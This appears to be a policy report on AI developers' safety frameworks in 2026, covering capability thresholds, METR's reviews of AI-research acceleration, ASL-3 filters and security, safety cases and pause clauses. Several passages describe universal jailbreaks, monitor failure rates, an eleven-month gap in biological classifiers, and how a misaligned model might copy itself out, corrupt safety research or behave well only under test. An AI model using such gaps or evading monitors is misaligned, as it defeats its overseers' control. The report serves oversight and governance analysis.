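The argument for this precautionary rule is that adding unnecessary safeguards does much less harm than leaving out necessary ones. Unneeded filters on Opus 4 would have inconvenienced some biologists and used some computing power, while releasing a dangerous model without filters could have helped someone start an epidemic. The rule was also easy to follow here, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could still release the model. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning when it tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026. A company would find it much harder to act on mere doubt if its policy required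 it to stop training.

A developer can also avoid the rule by raising the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models might give significant help to attackers seeking new biological or chemical weapons, but that they did not meet the threshold as reworded in May. The company would have struggled to rule out that they met the old threshold.

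### The AI-research threshold from February to August 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to test whether its models had reached a capability threshold. In February, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

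Anthropic responded to this doubt by taking part of the precaution anyway. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how a model with aims of its own might do harm and what the company had done to prevent this. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was sensible, since the work was worth doing whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

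That month Anthropic also rewrote its policy and produced the first of its Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models. Relying in part on a survey of staff, Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not support this conclusion.

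METR thought the survey showed little either way because too few people had answered it, the answer choices were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The larger fault was in the reasoning, because Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely, and not whether it could speed research up a great deal while people still did much of it.

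METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and in the months since the release nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. The lack of such reports is decent evidence, but it is only available after a release, so a company could not use it to decide whether to release the model.

By the second Risk Report, on 14 August, the threshold concerned a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements from one model to the next. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic now had to rely on trends in its own research, which it said publicly pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

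The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that progress had more than doubled overall. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

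Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct but misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the date to which the report applied, had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers closest to the question, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

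So there was little disagreement about the facts in July, and the verdict depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic's answer was justified if a threshold counts as crossed only when that is more likely than not. But in 2025 it had acted on Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. By that standard, an estimate of 1.97 and a plausible case for more than two would have been ample reason to act.

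### Twice as fast as what?

METR conducted a much larger investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It received test scores for unreleased models and internal measures of training, and it interviewed about 15 members of staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that testers can score.

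Most of the evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of different difficulty into one score. This puts models from several years on the same scale, even after the best of them have saturated the easier tests. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

A ratio like this depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. Suppose the score rose by 10 points a year at first and by 19 points a year later, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier pace was actually 9.5 points, the ratio is exactly 2, so an error of half a point a year can change whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the earlier pace was 12 points, the ratio is about 1.6.

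The policy's threshold is a doubling of both Anthropic's expected pace and its fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. METR's reference period does not necessarily match either, and METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow in those years, so the earlier pace could well have been higher on the policy's terms. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. This may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests.

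The estimate of the new pace also depends on analysts' assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that Mythos gave Anthropic a one-off jump because it came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring such jumps. After adjusting for that jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, or 14 points a year in the example. However, including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is evidence against Ord's explanation, because a single jump should not make the later trend steeper.

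| How the analyst measures it | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| Mythos as a one-off jump | About 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with unpublished evidence | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

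METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives in the fourth row fit the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. METR's confidence came largely from evidence Anthropic would not let it publish.

A doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But hiring, new data or a single breakthrough would not easily explain why the faster pace had lasted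 a year. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours unaided.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approached the question from the other end, by working out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unpublished evidence. The calculation has three steps:

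1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' effort. To double it takes 4 times the effort (2²), and to triple it takes 9 times (3²).
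3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the effort has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is that it takes about 10 times the effort.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, about double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The match should not count for much, because staff voted by reacting to messages with emojis, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and Cotra says the true requirement could be substantially more or less than 10. Still, Cotra read METR's findings together with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

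### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it announced in its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. The prospectus had to describe the risks to its business, and Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

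Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in its current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, whereas the threshold also covers the pace of the company's research, including the pace it expects in the future.

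It makes sense to count expectations because researchers can test a model only after they have built it. A doubling in the scores therefore means that the research sped up some time before. If Anthropic waited for conclusive scores, its staff could have spent months using AI to build the next model under safeguards meant for a slower pace. The buffer in the 2023 policy addressed the same problem by triggering the warning early.

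However, a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing its forecasts of how future models would score. The policy already allowed Anthropic to act on expectations when it published its August report. It could have made the same determination then if its forecasts supported it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

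### Can outsiders check the developer's judgement?

Once the tests saturate, a developer has to judge for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it has a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's record in 2026 lends some support to this objection. In February it drew too strong a conclusion from a weak survey, and in August it told the public only the more reassuring side of a close decision. Both times, its public account made the threshold look further away than the evidence did. In November, just before a share sale, the company decided against its apparent interest, but the opposite decision would not have contradicted any published test either.

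The usual reply is that outside reviewers with deep enough access can check the developer's judgement, and METR did catch both of these problems. It said the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It also had sole control over its methods and conclusions. A member of the public reading the August report could not have worked out the 1.97 figure.

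But METR could show the public little of what it had seen, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a report meant to warn of dangerous acceleration would do harm if it helped competitors accelerate. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's private judgement instead of Anthropic's, though METR's is more independent.

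METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR found that much of the evidence it did see had several plausible readings, and its team did not fully agree. Access to records and interviews can help a reviewer catch a misleading summary or a careless count, but it cannot make up for a test that no longer distinguishes between models.

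Reviews also take time. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic's example figures imply that, at double the normal pace, training would have become about 3.9 times as effective in that time, just short of the fourfold increase that required new tests under the 2023 policy. The Indian Express lists two unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between August and October. METR's broader investigation was more current because it ended only a week before publication, but it took 11 weeks and the full-time attention of people who understood the subject. A developer that wants outside reviewers to check a decision before it acts has to give them access before the model is finished, or treat the threshold as met until they have reported.

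## Setting the safeguards for each level

Once a developer has decided which abilities would make a model dangerous, it has to choose safeguards for each one based on how the harm would happen. Suppose a model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. The amateur might sign up as a customer, so the developer needs safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who gets access. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters, so the developer also has to guard the weights.

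A model that is good at AI research is dangerous in another way. Its main users are the developer's own staff, and it may work for days on the company's computers, writing code that goes into the next model. If it had acquired aims of its own, it could do harm there even if no customer misused it and no one stole it. Filters on customers' questions would not prevent this, so the developer would need to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does.

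These differences also determine when each safeguard is due. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, so the developer needs security during development. Customers cannot misuse a model before its release, so safeguards against that can wait until then. The model itself could act harmfully once staff start using it, so safeguards against that have to be ready before internal deployment. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep training a model that needed ASL-3 once the security was in place, even if the safeguards against customer misuse were not.

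For a model at its High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI requires protection of the weights during development, safeguards against the model's own actions before large-scale internal deployment, and safeguards against misuse before release. A model that can break into other people's systems might also get past the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it.

### What the three companies require

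The table lists the safeguards in the policies of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google (April 2026). "None" means the policy attaches no safeguard of that kind to the threshold, though the company may have one anyway.

| Company and threshold | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 security or better | ASL-3 filters, monitoring and vetted access, or better | None |
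| New chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3 security | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses | None |
| Models that could sabotage high-stakes work | None | None | Risk Reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk |
| AI research | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers | In-house testers who find more weaknesses in the filters than paid outsiders do | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for problems; systematic tests of the models' behaviour |
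| **OpenAI** | | | |
| High, biological and chemical | High security controls | High safeguards before release | A safeguards report, if the model can also carry out long plans unsupervised |
| High, cyberattack | High security controls | High safeguards before release | High safeguards before large-scale internal deployment |
| High, AI research | High security controls | None | A safeguards report, if the model can also carry out long plans unsupervised |
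| Critical, all three areas | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| **Google** | | | |
| Lower threshold (TCL), weapons | Adequate security, with no set level | Assessment of the remaining risk before release | None |
| Lower threshold (TCL), evading oversight | Adequate security, with no set level | None | Assessment of the remaining risk before release and high-risk internal deployment |
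| CCL, weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | Security level 2+ | Safety case before release | None |
| CCL, acceleration of AI research | Security level 3 | Safety case before release and high-risk internal deployment | Same safety case |
| CCL, automation of AI research | Security level 4 | Safety case before release and high-risk internal deployment | Same safety case |

OpenAI's Critical row is empty because its policy requires only a halt at that level, and the company later had to devise safeguards for Astra. Anthropic used to have a similar gap. In 2025 it expected its upper thresholds to call for ASL-4, and said ASL-4 security would have to stop thieves working for a state, but it left the details for a later version of its policy. In February 2026 it stopped using numbered levels for future models, before it had written those details.

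Anthropic's rows show what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. It also lists what it thinks every developer should do, which is considerably more. At the AI research threshold, it recommends that stealing the weights should not help even attackers backed by the most capable states, and that internal controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Its own security plan at that threshold is to fund and complete some ambitious research projects. Those projects might not produce a defense that works, so Anthropic could carry out its plan in full and still fall well short of its recommendation.

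Google takes its security levels from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Roughly, level 2 should stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target, level 3 a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee, and level 4 the routine operations of the best state hackers. Google's level 2+ adds some protection against insiders and well-funded criminals to level 2. Google considers this enough for a model that could help with biological weapons, because the attackers who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be good at stealing weights. For cyberattacks, it accepts that states might want the model, but expects defenders to adapt and thinks tighter security would slow research too much. It reserves level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to quickly build something much more powerful.

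These levels are only recommendations. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies give comparable models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An employee who found a model at the automation threshold with only level 3 security would have good reason to ask questions, but would not yet have found a breach of the policy.

### Listing measures or stating an outcome

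A policy can list the measures a company must take, or it can state a result and leave the measures to the engineers. OpenAI's security controls are mostly a list. Staff must log in from company-managed devices with more than a password, several people must approve changes to critical systems, and security staff must be on call around the clock. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard starts from a result: the company should be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights.

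A list of required security measures is easy to check. For example, an auditor can find out in a day whether staff can log in with only a password. But a company can implement everything on its list and still have its model weights stolen through a weakness that nobody thought to include, and a list written for one generation of models may suit the next one badly. Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the specific measures RAND suggests, because it expects the right measures to change substantially.

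Safeguards should aim for an outcome, but outcomes are very hard to observe. If a company detects no thefts in a year, its security may be excellent, nobody may have tried, or someone may have succeeded undetected. People can also disagree about what the outcome means. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show by testing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to "consistently" get help that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic chose not to set a fixed number of testing hours or a passing score, reasoning that these should depend on how good its monitoring was and how quickly it could respond.

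Companies can get some of the benefits of both. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a way to measure how well it works and a score it has to reach. The measure can be a numerical result, such as how long the company takes to fix a known weakness or how many accounts a team of testers can open before anyone notices. Anthropic has promised to keep its filters at least as robust as the first ones it used, which testers can check by running the same attacks against the old and new filters.

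Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to take 5–10% of its employees, which would be 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. Anyone in the company could check that number, but it is weak evidence of good security because a team that size can still miss a vulnerability.

It is probably best for the company to make the outcome the standard and publish a dated list of the measures it currently uses. It could not drop a measure without explaining what replaces it. Engineers could then improve the safeguards freely, and an employee who noticed that a measure had disappeared would have something definite to report.

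### ASL-3 as an example

ASL-3 is the most fully documented set of safeguards in any of these policies. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Its deployment and security standards are aimed at different people.

The deployment standard is meant to stop someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree from using the model to obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a lot of time and skill and often goes wrong, so a model would help mainly by answering many questions over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore concentrates on "universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a way of writing to a model that gets it to ignore its safeguards, and a universal one works reliably on question after question. The standard is not meant to block every fact,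 such as the chemical formula for sarin, because that formula is easy to find elsewhere and brings someone hardly any closer to a weapon.

Access control determines which safeguards apply to each customer. Most customers get all of them, but a laboratory working on vaccines might legitimately need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic vets such users by hand, checking whether the organisation is genuine, how well it protects its information and whether it has followed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic exempts those that pass from some filters, but keeps monitoring them and can switch the filters back on.

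The filters, called classifiers, are separate language models that run during the conversation. To train them, Anthropic first wrote a document that sorted uses into those it prohibited, those that were acceptable but close to prohibited ones, and those that were plainly harmless. It then had a model generate training examples of each kind. Without the middle group, the classifiers would probably block a good deal of ordinary biology. Anthropic applied the first classifiers only to biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

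Classifiers still block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a way to reduce the effect of this in a later model by sending blocked requests to the less capable Opus 5 instead of refusing them. A biologist then gets a worse answer rather than none, and an attacker gets less help. Anthropic accepted this drawback for honest users because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

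Monitoring takes place after the conversation, when a slower and more powerful set of classifiers checks past exchanges for anything the first set missed. This is too late to block the answer, but staff can ban the user and repair the filter. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of one, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks.

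Anthropic calls this "defense in depth", meaning that each layer should catch some of what the others miss. If the live filter missed one dangerous conversation in 20, and the later review missed one in five of those, only one in 100 would escape both. This holds only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, since a fault that disabled both would let every dangerous conversation through.

The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by activist and criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and states that attack many targets at once using familiar methods. It does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic in particular, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. It covers attacks by ordinary employees, but not by those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened this last exclusion in May 2025.

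Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it reasoned that a model at this level should not make them much more dangerous. This is sensible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that mainly helps amateurs. It is a poor reason when the model is good at AI research, which any state would want to speed up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objected that the company was still working to the ASL-3 security standard in August 2026, when it had an internal model that was probably the best in the world.

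One of Anthropic's main security controls requires at least two people to authorize access to the weights, so a single dishonest or careless employee cannot copy them. Another limits how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and no more than a megabyte could leave each second, a thief would need over 11 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic also controls which programs can run on employees' computers. The plans it published in 2024 added tools that let researchers use a model without handling its weights, files of fake weights to lure intruders, and regular searches of its offices for listening devices.

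### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

After putting safeguards in place, a developer still has to show that they work well enough together. In its first framework, OpenAI did this by testing the model's dangerous abilities again with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question will get a very low score, but the score doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who kept trying.

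Companies now write a safety case, or something close to one. The author starts with the conclusion, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. OpenAI calls its version a Safeguards Report and suggests the kinds of claims it might contain. For a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the argument might go like this:

1. Ordinary users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and the filters block it. The evidence is how often skilled testers succeed, and how much time and money it takes them.
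2. Anyone who does get some help will lose access before it is enough. The evidence is how many planted conversations the monitors catch and how quickly staff respond.
3. Users who are exempt from the filters will not misuse the model. The evidence is how the company vets them and what they have done since.
4. Nobody in the relevant group of attackers can steal the weights. The evidence comes from security audits and simulated break-ins.
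5. Nobody can reach the model except through a route that the first four claims cover. The evidence is a complete list of who can use the model and how.

Laying out the argument like this lets a critic say exactly where it fails. If the testers had only a week, the first claim is weak, and the company can either give them longer or rely more on the second claim. The argument also depends heavily on the quality of the testers. The UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, according to thezvi's reading of the August 2026 Risk Report. A company that relied on its own testers might therefore think its filters were stronger than they were.

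Such a case is harder to make about a model's own behaviour. OpenAI could claim that the model cannot cause the harm without help, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need. People can test the monitors by posing as a misbehaving model, or by training a model to misbehave, and checking whether the monitors detect it. Good values are much harder to establish, because a model might behave well only in situations that look like tests.

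Anthropic's August report made a case of this kind, listing eight ways a misaligned model might lead to catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company, and arguing that each was unlikely. Much of the argument depended on the claim that current models are not very good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledged that if this was wrong, many of its other claims would fail too. thezvi thought this claim was probably true, but did not accept that ruling out the eight dangers showed the model was safe, because the company had designed its defenses with those eight in mind and a real failure might take a form not on the list.

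The same report included figures on how well Anthropic's internal monitoring worked. AI monitors first picked out suspicious behaviour, and a second stage removed false alarms so that researchers had only about 50 cases a week to read. The second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the real problems. A safety case has to count the problems that reach a person who can act on them, because the first stage's results alone would have made the system look far better than it was.

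### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed that some of the ASL-3 safeguards had not been running where Anthropic thought they were. AI companies pay large numbers of contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers on human feedback platforms, and use the results in training. Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025, but they did not cover any of the traffic from these platforms until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

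The cause was a setting intended for Anthropic's internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything on these platforms and the system from recording what they had flagged, so there was nothing to review later. Blocking and later review were supposed to be separate layers, but this setting disabled both. Vetting did not make up for this, because outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many of those vendors did not screen people well enough to keep out even the less capable attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop.

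When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a good or bad purpose.

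This is fairly reassuring, but although all 30 conversations in a random sample from the 378 were clean, there could still be about 35 bad ones among the rest. The result also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations, since nobody can read all 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. If weapon-makers need months of help, a brief exchange will be of little use to them, which is also why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. thezvi was less sure, because an attacker who had solved every problem except one might need only one good answer.

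Anthropic was more worried that the mistake implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms, even though the gap was open at the time. In August, Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

The gap would have disproved the fifth claim in the safety case above, that every route to the model is covered. Anthropic had put most of its effort into the first claim. It had tested its classifiers heavily and paid outsiders to attack them, and the results were probably accurate for the traffic that went through the classifiers. In May 2025, Anthropic published a table that matched each requirement of the deployment standard with the measures that met it, including "consistent" classifiers on the systems of outside partners. The table did not mention the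 feedback platforms. More attacks on the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because the testers were attacking classifiers that were switched on.

Checking coverage takes less expertise than testing a filter. A company can compare the number of exchanges its models handle on each platform with the number its classifiers examine. In this case, the counts would have differed by about 12 million a month. Each day, the company can also send a harmless test message, which the filters should always block, through every route and raise an alarm if an answer comes back. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards only once a year, and this gap opened and closed in less than a year.

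The feedback platforms had a second failure at about the same time. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. The company's own monitoring had again not flagged the problem. For roughly two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of the report and found that nobody had taken any weights or customer data.

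Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, reports that the company extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than required.

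## Writing the rule for when to stop

A company sometimes finishes a model before the safeguards for it are ready. The stopping rule says what the company must then hold back, and for how long. A complete rule has five parts:

1. Trigger: the test result or missing safeguard that starts the stop.
2. Scope: whether training, internal use or release has to halt.
3. Declaration: who decides that the trigger has occurred.
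4. Restart: what has to be true before work resumes.
5. Exceptions: when the company may carry on anyway.

The scope of a pause largely determines how much it hurts the company. A company that only delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, whereas stopping training also puts the company behind its rivals. For this reason, METR looked for halts to deployment and to development separately when it surveyed the twelve company policies. It found conditions for halting in most of them, but not all.

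### The clauses compared

The table paraphrases the rules in the current frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), the last version with a general promise to pause. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards and the company cannot put them in place at once | A model reaches a Critical threshold, or reaches High without the required safeguards | A model reaches a CCL and has no approved safety case |
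| What stops | Release of the model, storage of its weights, and training of any model at least as capable | Critical: further development. High: release, and for cyberattack also large-scale internal use | Release, and for AI research also high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | A governance body within the company |
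| Restart | The relevant ASL-3 standard is in place | OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards | The governance body finds the safety case adequate |
| Exceptions | Temporary measures that give the same assurance; reckless rivals | Rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards | Security levels are recommendations, and may depend on what others do |

Anthropic wrote the most detailed clause. It would first look for temporary measures that were as good as ASL-3 but quicker to set up, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network or sending questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these steps only rarely. If a model in training reached the effective compute of the one that had needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would also pause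 training until that security was ready.

This clause covered only ASL-3. For the higher thresholds, Anthropic promised to work out the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached them. It never wrote the ASL-4 standard, so if a model had reached one of those thresholds, the company would have had to stop with no written condition for resuming.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to "halt further development". It does not cover whether staff may keep using the model they already have. Read literally, the rule ends the halt once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, although the framework separately requires those safeguards to be in place during development.

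Google's rule applies mainly at release, when a model needs an approved safety case. For training, Google said in its first framework, in 2024, that it would put deployment or further development on hold, or take other precautions. In the second version, in February 2025, it said only that the response to a dangerous model "may involve" such a hold, so an employee could not accuse Google of breaking that sentence, whatever it did.

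### A model clause

A company could cover all five parts in a few lines:

> If tests show that a model has reached the cyberattack threshold, or cannot rule this out, the company will, within 24 hours, stop training the model and stop all internal use except safety testing. It will not release the model. The head of safety declares the stop. Work resumes when an outside reviewer confirms in writing that the required safeguards are effective. The board may grant an exception only by a published vote that states the added risk.

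Each part closes off a way to comply with the rule while defeating its purpose.

| Part removed | What the company could then do |
|---|---|
| "or cannot rule it out" | Keep training for months while the tests remain inconclusive |
| "within 24 hours" | Agree that the model has reached the threshold, but finish the training run first |
| The halt to training | Withhold this model and turn it into a stronger one |
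| The halt to internal use | Run thousands of copies on its own computers to write code for the next model |
| The ban on release | Sell the model while its researchers stand idle |
| The head of safety | Wait for the manager in charge of the release to declare the stop |
| The outside reviewer | Restart after a few quiet weeks, because its own staff think the safeguards are good enough |
| The exception | Ignore or rewrite the whole rule in an emergency, since it has no other way out |

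A clause this strict would make the company stop frequently, because tests often fail to rule out a danger, and its managers would soon want easier tests. A more practical version might block a release when tests leave doubt but require firmer evidence to stop training. For the AI-research threshold, it should also block internal use when tests leave doubt, because the danger would arise there.

### Exceptions for competition

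The exception companies care about most would let them continue if their rivals do not stop. METR suggested one in its original 2023 proposal. A developer could continue if it thought the risk from other companies was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

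According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance institute GovAI, Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

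OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

Those conditions make OpenAI's exception narrower than Anthropic's, which Anthropic could have used based on a forecast. But the last condition compares OpenAI with the least careful company in the field. If a rival's filters stopped 50% of attacks, OpenAI could meet that condition with filters that stopped 60%.

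Google had gone further in February 2025, when it described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these exceptions suits some dangers better than others. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, filters on an equally capable model will prevent little harm. But a model that might act on aims of its own is just as dangerous when a rival has one too. If each of two such models has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would cover this case if the company applied it honestly, but Anthropic's footnote required no such check.

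### The early dispute over pausing

People were already arguing in 2023 about whether these policies were real promises to pause. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* presented them as a better-designed pause that would begin when models became dangerous. In the same month, Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, called them risk management done wrong. Campos argued that a company in an established industry first decides how much risk is acceptable, as a probability of a given harm, and then shows that it is below that level. The AI policies did not set such a level, so when the time came to pause, a company could decide that the remaining risk was acceptable.

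Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, accepted much of this description. His 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases in order to learn from it. He said they were often vague and came with little justification. But he thought research on AI risk could take decades to reach the standard of an industry such as nuclear power, and that companies should meanwhile try something, notice the problems and revise. Critics would do better to ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the open questions.

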